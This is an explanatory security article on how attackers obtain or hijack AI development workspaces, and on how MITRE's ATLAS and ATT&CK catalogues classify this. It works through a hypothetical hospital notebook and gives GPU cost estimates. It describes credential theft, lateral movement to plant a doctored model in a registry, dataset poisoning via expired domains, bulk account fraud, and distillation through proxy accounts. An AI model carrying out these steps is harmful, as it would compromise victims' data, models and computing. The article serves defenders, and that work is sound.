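# How attackers acquire and hijack AI development workspaces

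## What is an AI development workspace, and why would an attacker want one?

An AI development workspace is a computing environment where people build, train or test machine-learning models. It can be a notebook server (a program that lets a user run code on a machine through a web browser), a notebook managed by a cloud provider, or a compute cluster (a group of machines that share jobs under one scheduler). Attackers can acquire a workspace by signing up for, renting or buying one under a real or false identity, or they can hijack one by taking control of somebody else's.

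### From the browser to the GPU

Suppose Ines, a data scientist at a hospital, is training a model to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays. She works in Jupyter, open-source notebook software widely used in data science. A notebook opens in the browser as a document divided into cells of text or code. When Ines runs a code cell, the browser sends the code to the notebook server, which passes it to a kernel, a separate process that executes it and returns the result. The same browser window has a file browser and a terminal, where she can type commands directly to the machine. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), a survey of threats to notebooks on research supercomputers, lists the file browser, the terminal and cells from untrusted sources among the openings for an attacker.

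By default, a Jupyter server requires users to log in with a credential, which is any password, key or token that proves an identity to a service. When the server starts, it generates a token, a long random string, and prints a web address that contains it. Anyone who has the address can log in. Jupyter leaves finer controls off by default, so every logged-in user can read files, change them and run code.

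The notebook server runs on a machine that Ines rents through SageMaker, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building models. The machine has a GPU, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training. Notebook users have root access, meaning full administrator rights on the machine, unless somebody turns it off. AWS says in *Control root access to a SageMaker notebook instance* that it gives this access because data scientists keep trying out new tools, and many need root access to install them. For bigger training runs, Ines sends jobs to a cluster that runs Ray, open-source software for spreading work over many machines.

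Ines's code also needs permission to fetch the X-rays. It gets this from an execution role, the cloud identity that a workspace's code runs under, which determines what the code may read, change or start. When a cell requests a file, Amazon's systems check the role's permissions, regardless of who typed the cell. According to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, the standard set-up procedure automatically attaches a ready-made policy whose permissions are "fairly broad". The policy lets code list the contents of any storage container (a "bucket"), but code can read and write files only if the name of the file or its bucket contains "sagemaker" or "aws-glue". The hospital keeps its X-rays in a bucket named after the radiology department, so an administrator in a hurry has given the role access to every bucket the hospital owns.

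Such a role usually allows more than data access. The sample policies in AWS's *Permissions*, a chapter of an older white paper, let a notebook's role start training jobs, pass those jobs their own role, upload software images and deploy a finished model.

Ines needs separate credentials for systems that the role can't access. One of these is the hospital's own tracking server, which records each training run, and Ines has pasted its password into a notebook cell. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes the same habit in attacks that IBM's X-Force Red team simulated for clients. A data scientist's notebook held a tracking server's credentials in plain text, and they were enough to log in and download models. Hawkins adds that environment variables, the settings a machine passes to the programs it runs, often hold credentials for tracking servers and company data stores.

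Artifact storage holds the files that every training run produces, including the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model registry tracks the versions fit for use, and the hospital's diagnostic software loads its model from there.

Ines's notebook also loads packages, which are libraries of code that other people wrote and published, and that code runs with the same permissions as her own. Tenable (2026), a company that sells cloud security software, found that 86% of organisations host third-party packages with critical vulnerabilities and that 13% had deployed packages with a known history of compromise. Those figures cover cloud environments in general. They describe the supply of code that a workspace draws on, but give little indication of how often a bad package ends up in a notebook.

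### Why workspaces are often less guarded than production systems

An AI development workspace has to run whatever code its user enters, whereas a production system, the kind that serves customers or patients, usually runs a fixed set of programs that somebody has reviewed.

Remote code execution means running one's own code on another party's machine over a network. According to Cloudflare's *What is remote code execution?*, attackers generally achieve it through vulnerabilities in web applications and network infrastructure. It would be an emergency on a payroll system, but notebooks are designed to allow it. "The whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution," Jupyter's developers write, and they don't want to limit it. A stranger who obtains Ines's web address can therefore run code on the hospital's machine without exploiting any bug.

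Workspace software also has bugs. The public register of security flaws is the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in which each entry, also called a CVE, gives one flaw in one product an identifier. The non-profit organisation MITRE has maintained the list since 1999 and assigns identifiers alongside authorised vendors and researchers, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an introduction from the US standards agency NIST. Jiang, Pressato and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem*, collected 60 CVE reports on notebook infrastructure from 2015 to 2024 and found that most of the serious ones concerned web security or access control. The number of reports mentioning Jupyter notebooks doubled between 2023 and 2024, although closer scrutiny could explain that rise as easily as worse software. A notebook that its owner has left open without a password will normally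 have no CVE, because the software is working as configured, so an inventory of known flaws will not reveal it.

Part of the problem is that Jupyter's designers had a single user on a single computer in mind, while organisations now run it on corporate networks, in the cloud and on shared platforms. Jiang and colleagues also found changes to Jupyter's code that deliberately relaxed security settings so that individual users would not have to configure encryption. That trade-off is reasonable on a laptop but not on a server that strangers can reach. Jupyter's *Running a notebook server* directs anyone who wants to support several users to a separate product, JupyterHub.

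*The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the San Diego Supercomputer Center launched notebooks with default settings over unencrypted connections, where an eavesdropper could steal both the address and the password. The centre's policy treats a notebook as "a backdoor into the user's account". Staff ran an education campaign and recommended two safer methods, but both took manual work, and users who faced extra steps went back to "the easy insecure thing". The centre eventually built a service that produces an encrypted, token-protected link with little effort from the user. This suggests that inconvenience kept users from working securely more than ignorance did, at least among scientists who are not computer specialists.

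Sharing a cluster adds another weakness. Ray's *Security*, the project's guidance for operators, states that Ray does not enforce isolation between jobs on a cluster, has no access controls between the developers using it, and relies on a safe network and trusted code. Anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard or job service can run code on the whole cluster. Ray has supported token login since version 2.52, but its developers say this should supplement network isolation, not replace it. If a colleague of Ines's runs a careless script on the hospital's cluster, Ray itself does not stop the script from reaching the X-ray job.

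Some risky settings are also defaults that nobody revisits. A SageMaker notebook set up outside a private network has direct internet access by default, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI controls*. Tenable (2025) found that 91% of organisations using SageMaker had at least one notebook with root access on, and that 77% of those using the equivalent notebooks in Google's Vertex AI had at least one running under a default account with excessive permissions. Tenable's *Who's Afraid of AI Risk in Cloud Environments?* attributes the Google case to providers building services on top of each other, so that a new AI product inherits a risky setting from the service beneath it.

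The "at least one" measure counts an organisation even if it has only one such notebook among hundreds. The Google figure is more worrying because an overprivileged account affects what code can do elsewhere in the cloud, while root access is limited to one machine. Tenable also reports a critical vulnerability in 70% of cloud workloads with AI software installed, compared with 50% of those without. These workloads were already in production, so the comparison cannot show that workspaces are worse than production systems, but it does suggest that AI software tends to come with unpatched flaws.

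Tightening workspace security slows research, even at a company with money and specialists. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some research-cluster workloads that could execute code or reach the internet, and examined each one before letting it resume. The stricter standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and a significant number of workloads were still paused in mid-August. A smaller organization, such as a hospital with two data scientists, is unlikely to go that far unless something prompts it to.

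### What an attacker gains

An intruder in Ines's workspace can gain computing power, credentials, models and data, and a position inside the hospital's network.

An attacker who takes over the workspace can use its computing power immediately, because the GPU is already running and the hospital pays for it. The attacker can make money from it by mining cryptocurrency, which *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* lists with ransomware and data theft among the attacks on notebooks. How much computing power the attacker can get depends on the execution role. If the role can start training jobs, an attacker in one modest notebook can use it to rent many GPUs, up to the account's quota, which is the provider's limit on how much of a resource an account may start.

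Stolen credentials can remain useful after the intruder loses access to the notebook. If Ines notices something odd and shuts the notebook down, the mining stops, but the password for the tracking server works until somebody changes it. The intruder can use the password from any machine that can reach the server, or sell it.

The gains most specific to AI work are models and data. According to Hawkins, a competitor can copy a stolen model to save the cost of development, a fraudster who has a bank's fraud detector can work out which transactions it misses, and someone else may add hidden behaviour to a model and pass it on. The code around the model can be worth stealing too. RAND, a research institute, points out that a company can keep its model weights on a few secured servers, while the insights behind its algorithms are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.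 Ines's notebook holds some of that code. It also has access to thousands of patients' X-rays, and their theft would cause the hospital more trouble than the loss of the model.

Finally, a workspace gives an attacker a position from which to reach other systems. Moving from one compromised system to others is called lateral movement. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* describes it as exploring the network to find a target, then passing through several systems and accounts to get there, often with legitimate credentials, which attract less notice than an intruder's own tools. It lists model registries, experiment trackers and training pipelines among the likely next targets in AI environments. From Ines's notebook, the intruder logs in to the tracking server with the pasted password, finds the registry's location and replaces the pneumonia model with a doctored copy. Some model file formats can run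 code when a program opens them, and Hawkins shows how a tampered file of this kind gives an attacker control of the system that loads it. The hospital's diagnostic software loads its model from the registry every morning, so the doctored copy could reach it even if it is far better defended than the notebook.

### Workshop and target

Besides attacking a workspace like Ines's, an attacker can use one to prepare an attack on somebody else. MITRE's *AI Development Workspaces*, an entry in its ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes this use. Developing an attack on a model often takes expensive computing, so attackers may try to use free services such as Google Colaboratory anonymously, or rent machines from the large cloud providers. They may also spread the work over several workspaces to avoid detection.

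The fraudster could also work without a stolen model, by training an imitation of the bank's fraud detector on a rented GPU and testing disguised transactions against it until some get past it. The bank sees none of this because none of it touches the bank's systems. Only the GPU provider could notice, and to the provider the work looks much like any other customer's training job.

Whether a case is acquisition or hijacking depends on who owns the workspace, and two situations are easy to misclassify. A fraudster who opens a cloud account with a stolen payment card has acquired a workspace, because the account is the fraudster's own even though the identity is false. An intruder who uses the hospital's stolen keys to start a new machine in the hospital's account has hijacked a workspace. No employee ever used that machine, but it belongs to the hospital and appears on its bill.

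An attacker can use a hijacked workspace to build tools for other attacks and also steal what it holds. If the fraudster breaks into Ines's notebook and trains the imitation detector there, the hospital pays for the GPU, and any traffic from the notebook to the bank comes from a hospital's address. The fraudster can also reach the X-rays and the tracking-server password. When the hospital finds the intruder, it has to work out both what it lost and what the intruder did to others from its machine.

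## How do the attack catalogues describe this step?

MITRE runs two catalogues that cover the acquisition of workspaces. ATT&CK, the older and broader one, lists techniques that intruders use against computer systems in general. ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, covers attacks that involve AI. Every entry has a code so that different organisations can be sure they are discussing the same thing. ATLAS codes begin with "AML".

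### Tactics, techniques and case studies

In ATLAS, a tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. When a fraudster rents a GPU to train an imitation of a bank's fraud detector, the tactic is Resource Development, the technique is Acquire Infrastructure and the sub-technique is AI Development Workspaces. Once training starts, the tactic changes to AI Attack Staging, in which attackers tailor an attack to their target, and the technique becomes Create Proxy AI Model.

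A case study breaks one incident or experiment into numbered steps and labels each step with a technique and the tactic it served. Many case studies are exercises that researchers ran to show that an attack could work, although Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide, describes the case studies as real-world attacks. The number of case studies for a technique is therefore a poor measure of how often criminals use it.

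MITRE's ATLAS catalogue changes quickly. It had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and more than 60 in the July 2026 data file (MITRE, 2026). ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). MITRE also renames and moves entries. For example, publishing poisoned datasets and publishing poisoned models used to be separate techniques but are now sub-techniques of a single entry. Citations of ATLAS codes should therefore include the release.

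### Acquire Infrastructure and its six sub-techniques

MITRE defines Resource Development (AML.TA0003) as "creating, purchasing, or compromising/stealing resources" that attackers can use to support targeting. These resources include infrastructure, accounts, capabilities and AI artifacts such as models and datasets. One technique under this tactic, Acquire Infrastructure (AML.T0008), covers attackers who "buy, lease, or rent infrastructure". This includes cloud servers, web domains, mobile phones and even a printed pattern that confuses a camera. Free services count too, although MITRE notes that they are usually limited. Rented infrastructure can help attackers because traffic to a well-known service looks normal, and some rented machines are hard to trace to a person and quick to shut down.

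Each technique also has a maturity rating, which MITRE introduced in September 2025 to show how much evidence there is of its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red team exercise (a mock attack the target authorised) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident aimed at an AI system. MITRE rates Acquire Infrastructure "Realized" overall, but the ratings of its six sub-techniques vary.

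| Sub-technique | What the attacker obtains | Maturity | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Development Workspaces (AML.T0008.000) | GPUs and cloud services for developing an attack | Demonstrated | May 2021 |
| Consumer Hardware (AML.T0008.001) | Ordinary devices that the attacker controls completely and that can be hard to trace | Realized | May 2021 |
| Domains (AML.T0008.002) | Web domains, including expired ones that AI datasets still point to | Demonstrated | March 2025 |
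| Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003) | Stickers, disguises, laser pointers and other objects that disrupt a model or its sensors | Demonstrated | March 2025 |
| Serverless (AML.T0008.004) | Cloud functions that run without a server of the attacker's own, with traffic that resembles the provider's | Feasible | April 2025 |
| AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005) | Access to AI models through a commercial reseller | Realized | March 2026 |

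In a real case of the newest sub-technique, AI Service Proxies, three AI companies reached Anthropic's Claude through resellers. In an experiment with the Domains sub-technique, researchers bought expired domains that a web-scale dataset still listed, which would have let them replace part of the training data. They showed that poisoning as little as 0.01% of the data could make an attack succeed.

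MITRE rates a technique by the strongest evidence it has accepted, not by how common or harmful the technique is. A rating can also lag behind the catalogue's own cases. In one of them (AML.CS0029), a researcher used Google Apps Script, a serverless service, to collect a user's conversation from Google's Bard chatbot. That looks like a demonstration on a realistic system, but MITRE still rates Serverless as Feasible, possibly because it filed this step under the parent technique, Acquire Infrastructure, rather than Serverless.

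The Demonstrated rating for AI Development Workspaces probably understates how often attackers acquire them. Few people are in a position to notice, and a Realized rating requires an incident aimed at an AI system. A criminal who opens free cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency acquires the same sort of workspace, but the mining would not count.

### The GPT-2 replication

Case study AML.CS0007 describes how researchers rebuilt GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and at first released only in smaller versions because of concerns about misuse. MITRE divides the project into five steps:

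1. **Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000).** The researchers used the public documentation on GPT-2 to learn about its dataset, its architecture and its hyperparameters, the settings that control a training run. The tactic is Reconnaissance.
2. **Models (AML.T0002.001).** They obtained a reference implementation of Grover, a similar model that was publicly available. This step and the next two come under Resource Development.
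3. **Datasets (AML.T0002.000).** They manually recreated the dataset from the original GPT-2 paper, using the documentation they had gathered.
4. **AI Development Workspaces (AML.T0008.000).** They used TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that gave researchers free computing, "via their academic credentials".
5. **Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts (AML.T0005.000).** They changed Grover's objective function, the quantity that training tries to improve, to match GPT-2's. Then they trained the model on their recreated dataset, starting with Grover's hyperparameters. The tactic is AI Attack Staging.

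The resulting model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets. It was a functional copy, meaning it behaved like the original without containing OpenAI's weights.

This was legitimate research. The "academic credentials" appear to mean the researchers' university standing rather than a stolen password. They used the programme for its intended purpose, and the case mentions no false identity or break-in. MITRE included the project because a bad actor could follow the same procedure and use the copy maliciously.

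The case supports only part of the description of AI Development Workspaces. It shows that rebuilding a model can take more computing power than a small team has available, and that a free programme can supply it. Nothing in the case indicates that the GPT-2 researchers hid their identities or used several workspaces, so evidence for those practices has to come from elsewhere.

Of the later cases, numbered AML.CS0005 to AML.CS0067 (the last in the July release), ten use Acquire Infrastructure or one of its sub-techniques, but only the GPT-2 replication uses AI Development Workspaces. In eight of the ten, researchers or red team members acquired the infrastructure. The other two cases involve the three AI companies and Storm-2139, a group that sold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service through stolen customer credentials.

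Inconsistent labelling could hide further examples. In AML.CS0051, researchers obtained a web domain, but MITRE gave that step the parent code instead of the code for Domains. Three other cases, involving Google Apps Script, a server for receiving stolen data and the infrastructure behind Storm-2139's resale business, also have only the parent code. None of the four describes a place where somebody built or trained a model, so the GPT-2 case seems to be the only example in that range.

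The entry has changed little in substance. MITRE created it in May 2021 and last modified it on 27 May 2026, but almost every other technique in the file has the same modification date, which suggests a bulk edit.

### How ATLAS records a hijack

The Resource Development tactic includes "compromising/stealing" resources, while the Acquire Infrastructure technique covers buying, leasing and renting. If an attacker breaks into a hospital's notebook server and trains a model there, the attack fits the tactic but not the technique.

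ATLAS mentions hijacked infrastructure in another entry. MITRE's *Stage Capabilities* (AML.T0079) covers attackers setting up their tools before using them, on infrastructure that may be rented or "otherwise compromised". The entry describes what attackers place on a machine they already control, but not how they took control of it.

MITRE codes the takeover as an ordinary intrusion. ShadowRay (AML.CS0023), a campaign against exposed Ray clusters, starts with Active Scanning (AML.T0006), in which attackers look for clusters they can reach. MITRE codes entry into a cluster as Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049), under the tactic Initial Access, and collecting the keys stored there as Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055), under Credential Access. The case has no Resource Development step, even though the attackers gained the use of expensive GPUs.

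The LLMjacking case (AML.CS0030) has a similar pattern. The attackers exploited a public-facing application, found unsecured credentials and used them to enter the victims' cloud accounts. MITRE records that entry as Valid Accounts (AML.T0012). The case has Resource Development steps for a program that tests stolen keys and another that lets customers share access to the victims' models, but none for the stolen computing power.

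The same product can therefore appear in different parts of the catalogue. The description of AI Development Workspaces gives Google Colaboratory (Colab) as an example because an attacker can sign up for it. In AML.CS0018, the victim works in Colab. An attacker shares a notebook containing malicious code, and when the victim runs it, the code gains access to the victim's Google Drive. MITRE records the delivery of that notebook as AI Software (AML.T0010.001), a form of supply-chain compromise.

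This treatment makes sense for the workspace's owner. If the fraudster breaks into Ines's notebook at the hospital, her colleagues need to know how the intruder got in and which credentials were on the machine, and the intrusion codes cover both. But investigators at the bank, the fraudster's real target, want to record where the imitation fraud detector came from. To them, the hospital's notebook is a resource that the attacker developed. They can apply Acquire Infrastructure more broadly than it is defined, or they can describe the hospital's intrusion in full and leave the reader to work out its purpose.

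A separate ATLAS entry for compromised workspaces would solve the bank's problem, but it would overlap with the intrusion codes, and analysts would have to decide when to use it. An intruder who takes over a GPU cluster may not have decided whether to mine cryptocurrency there or prepare an attack on somebody else, and investigators may never find out the intruder's intent.

### Three separate entries in ATT&CK

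ATT&CK distinguishes between acquiring infrastructure and compromising it, which ATLAS does not. ATT&CK's own Acquire Infrastructure entry (T1583) covers attackers who buy, lease or rent infrastructure. Compromise Infrastructure (T1584) covers attackers who take over a third party's infrastructure and use it in later stages of an operation. Both come under Resource Development, and they have several matching sub-techniques, including domains, servers and serverless functions.

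Resource Hijacking (T1496) belongs to a different tactic, Impact, which concerns harm to the victim. It covers using a compromised system's resources for demanding work such as cryptocurrency mining. The fraudster who rents a GPU uses T1583. If the fraudster instead breaks into Ines's notebook to prepare the attack on the bank, that is T1584. An intruder who mines cryptocurrency on the notebook uses T1496. One intrusion can involve both T1584 and T1496, because T1584 concerns the attacker's preparations and T1496 concerns the effect on the owner.

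MITRE links ATLAS's Acquire Infrastructure technique to ATT&CK's T1583, and neither the ATLAS technique nor any of its sub-techniques links to T1584. AI Development Workspaces has no ATT&CK counterpart of its own. Serverless links to ATT&CK's serverless entry (T1583.007), which is a natural match. AI Service Proxies links to the same entry, but the match is awkward because a business that resells access to AI models is more than cloud infrastructure.

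The catalogues also describe stolen computing power differently. ATT&CK's Resource Hijacking code describes what the attacker does, while in the ShadowRay and LLMjacking cases ATLAS records the cost to the victim, as financial harm (AML.T0048.000). The ATLAS code also covers a fraudulent wire transfer and a false claim for unemployment benefits, so searching for it returns cases that don't involve hijacked GPUs. The ATT&CK code is therefore better for finding or counting thefts of computing power.

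ATT&CK is expanding its coverage of AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks in version 20, released on 13 October 2026. The release added techniques that focus on AI or that AI makes possible, and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The two catalogues are therefore likely to overlap more, and a full account of a hijacked workspace may need codes from both.

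### Why the entry seems to have no mitigation

ATLAS also lists mitigations, defensive measures linked to the techniques they counter, but it appears to have none for AI Development Workspaces. A third-party copy of MITRE's data from May 2026 has no mitigation for the technique, and none of the first ten mitigations in the July release (AML.M0000 to AML.M0009) is linked to it or its parent technique. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, connects attacks with defences through the "artifacts" they involve, such as files, accounts and network traffic. It also has no artifacts for this technique.

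The other four steps of the GPT-2 replication do have mitigations. MITRE advises organisations to disclose less about the data, models and algorithms they use in production, which would have made the first step harder. It also advises limiting the release of datasets, architectures and trained models, which applies to the second and third steps. Both measures can make it harder to train an accurate copy in the fifth. OpenAI had only partial control even over those steps, because it could not have withheld Grover, which was another team's model.

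OpenAI had no part in the fourth step, in which the researchers obtained computing from Google. MITRE addresses this problem in ATT&CK's Acquire Infrastructure entry with a mitigation called Pre-compromise, which amounts to a warning that ordinary preventive controls do little against activity outside an organisation's own defences. In ATLAS, MITRE also notes that some AI Attack Staging techniques are difficult to mitigate because attackers can carry them out offline.

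Even where a catalogue lists no mitigation, a cloud provider can ask for identification, limit the number of GPUs a new account may start or close a suspicious account. The closest advice in those ten mitigations is to verify people's identities before giving new accounts access to a model registry, but that protects the registry's owner. A similar check before a provider hands out GPUs would hinder someone who wanted to remain anonymous, but it would not have stopped the GPT-2 researchers, who used their real academic standing.

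When an attacker hijacks a workspace, by contrast, the owner can see and control the machine, so the gap in ATLAS is a practical problem as well as one of classification. A hospital that looked up only AI Development Workspaces could conclude that it had no available defence, although the codes for an intrusion lead to measures it can take. For Valid Accounts, MITRE recommends restricting model registries and training data to approved identities, so that an intruder with a stolen account can reach only the models and data that the account's owner was allowed to use.

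## How do attackers obtain computing power without breaking in?

An attacker can sign up for a free service, apply for a research grant, rent machines or buy access to a model through a reseller. The choice depends largely on how much computing power the attack needs, and many attacks don't need much.

### What an attack costs to prepare

An attacker can poison a training dataset with hardly any computing power, because whoever downloads the dataset does the training. For the expired-domains experiment that MITRE catalogues, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that $60 would have bought enough domains to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets.

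Searching for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered so that a model misjudges them, takes more computing power. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack with GCG, a search method that uses gradients. A gradient shows how much each small change to the input would change the model's output. GCG uses the gradient to pick promising changes, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Bigger batches use more computing power and make the attack more effective, but only up to a point, because the gradient already indicates which changes matter most.

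Training an imitation of the target, called a proxy model, is usually the most expensive of the three. As a rough guide to the scale, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported in *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) that he retrained the largest version of GPT-2 for $672. This took 24 hours on one machine with eight H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU common in data centres, or 192 GPU-hours in total.

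The same run would cost about as much at October 2026 prices, though the cost varies widely by provider. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions at specialist GPU clouds was well below the median advertised rate, which came from 36 listings by 34 providers. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives the range across providers and the AWS price for prepaid blocks of time. First attempts often fail, so the last column allows for five runs.

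| Price basis | Per GPU-hour | One run (192 GPU-hours) | Five runs (960 GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest provider in the comparison (Vast.ai) | $1.49 | $286 | $1,430 |
| Transaction index | $2.74 | $526 | $2,630 |
| Median advertised rate | $3.53 | $678 | $3,389 |
| AWS prepaid block | $5.97 | $1,146 | $5,731 |
| Dearest provider in the comparison (Azure) | $6.98 | $1,340 | $6,701 |

The fraudster imitating a bank's fraud detector would probably pay less than this, since a model that scores rows of transaction data is usually much smaller than GPT-2. Imitating a current frontier model would cost far more. For models between those extremes, one person with a payment card can afford the computing, and the attacker's time may be worth more than the bill.

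It is unclear whether criminals do much of this work. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese and colleagues found that the attackers they could observe mostly used simple manual methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they drew on collaboration between industry and academia and could not identify anyone who computed gradients for a real attack.

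More recent work has mostly repeated the finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains that gradients would be impractical against software that looks for intruders in network traffic because outsiders can't see the model's gradients, operators don't design these systems to answer outsiders' queries, and the features of network traffic constrain one another. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues, not a new search, for the claim that no real attacker has used gradients.

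Despite this finding, attackers may still have a use for GPUs. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, an attacker could replace gradients with random changes and keep whichever works best. This still requires running a model many times. Defenders can't see these searches, so they could also go uncounted. The best evidence of anyone training on a target's outputs at scale involves AI companies copying a competitor, and those companies had far more money than a typical fraudster.

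### Free notebooks and trials

Attackers can get computing power from free notebooks and trial accounts without paying, though doing so takes time. The provider typically has the user's email address, network address and a record of how heavily the machine is used, and perhaps a phone number or card details. It may also store the notebook, but the code would look ordinary.

The main limit is the size of the machine. Free services usually restrict the length of a session and offer one modest GPU when one is available, and a training run doesn't divide easily among several of them. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, ConnorJL describes a similar problem from 2019. ConnorJL was then a computer science undergraduate in Munich with access to several of Google's TPUs (chips designed for machine learning). The student had tested the code thoroughly on one TPU, but it crashed when run on two linked together.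 Google's documentation described a feature for linking them that Google had not implemented. The intended solution was a "pod", a large group of TPUs that work as one machine.

Software for splitting up training has improved since then, but free sessions on separate accounts still lack the fast connections that large training runs need. Cryptocurrency mining and random searches for adversarial inputs are easier to divide because each machine can test candidates without waiting for the others. Someone with many free accounts can therefore do a lot of mining or searching, but would struggle to train a large model.

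### Research grants

ConnorJL, a student, got TPUs from TensorFlow Research Cloud, the Google programme that also supplied the separate GPT-2 replication in MITRE's catalogue. Whenever the project ran short of computing power, the student mentioned it to the programme's staff, and "they usually just gave me what I asked for". On two occasions they provided a pod. By the student's account, the larger pod was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used, although Google could take it back at any time. Training took about a week, with interruptions.

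The student had no funding and had never used TPUs. Google asked for no rigorous qualifications or formal application. The student still spent about 200 hours on the project and €600–800 on cloud services to build the dataset, test the code and run experiments.

The project was honest, and the student was open about it. The student attended a known university and was also using Google's TPUs for a neuroscience project at a Max Planck institute. But a dishonest applicant with a plausible project could have had the same conversations with Google. Having to deal with Google directly would deter many criminals, since they would have to keep up a false story with people who might ask questions. AI chips were also easier to get in 2019, and one generous programme from that time is weak evidence of how grant-givers behave now.

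Public supercomputing centres have much larger machines. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre runs Alps, which has 10,752 GPUs. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic et al., 2025) reports that the centre's staff "encountered attempts to run a captcha cracker on our infrastructure". Captchas are tests that websites use, often on sign-up forms, to tell people from programs, so a program that solves them is useful to anyone who wants accounts in bulk. The paper doesn't identify who made the attempts, so they could have been grant abuse by an approved user or hijacking by an intruder.

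The centre generally tries to be a neutral provider and leaves ethical questions to other institutions and peer review, but Schuppli and colleagues say it can't fully do this when the safety of the infrastructure is at stake. A firewall monitors all outgoing traffic, and the centre aims to be able to cut off suspicious jobs quickly. Staff also forbid web crawling on Alps, partly because outside services might block the centre's network addresses in response. These measures could catch a captcha cracker running on live websites, but would be less likely to catch someone training one on images already in storage, because that produces little traffic.

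### Ordinary rental and false identities

Renting gives an attacker more computing power than a free service does, without the scrutiny of a grant application. The provider knows the name on the account, the payment method, the network address, and how many GPUs the customer used and for how long. It doesn't usually inspect what the customer's code computes, and customers with confidential data, such as a hospital processing patient records, would not want it to.

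A successful payment proves little about the customer. MITRE ATT&CK's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020) records that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, bought infrastructure with stolen and laundered cryptocurrency. The entry suggests scanning the internet for distinctive traces of attackers' servers, but this works only on machines that answer outside connections, so it would miss a rented GPU that trains a model without answering them.

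Scarcity has at times been a more effective limit. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. GPUs available without a long contract had sold out, and customers who had them were keeping them. Shortages are hardest on people who want a few machines at short notice, which probably includes most attackers. Shortages also make other people's GPUs more tempting to steal.

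Attackers can get around the limit on one account by opening more. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an extreme case in *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* (2023). A group that Unit 42 calls Automated Libra created more than 130,000 accounts on services such as GitHub and Heroku to mine cryptocurrency. The group automated the sign-up process, including the captchas, and never paid the bills it ran up on some paid services.

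Every account in such a scheme needs an email address and often a phone number or payment card. If these cost the attacker more than the account is worth, opening accounts in bulk is unprofitable. The attacker can save money by reusing a card or phone number, but the provider can then use it to link the accounts.

### AI service proxies

An AI service proxy resells access to a model by forwarding each customer's prompt through one of its own accounts and returning the answer. The company that runs the model can read the prompt and see which account sent it, but it doesn't learn who the customer is. Some proxies also sell access through stolen credentials, a practice called LLMjacking.

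The customer gets a model's answers but no control over the machine that produces them. Those answers are enough for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, says the laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

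| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
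| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Anthropic says the campaigns stood out because variations on one prompt would arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

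The proxies made detection harder by mixing the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time, some of them on other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The laboratories also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

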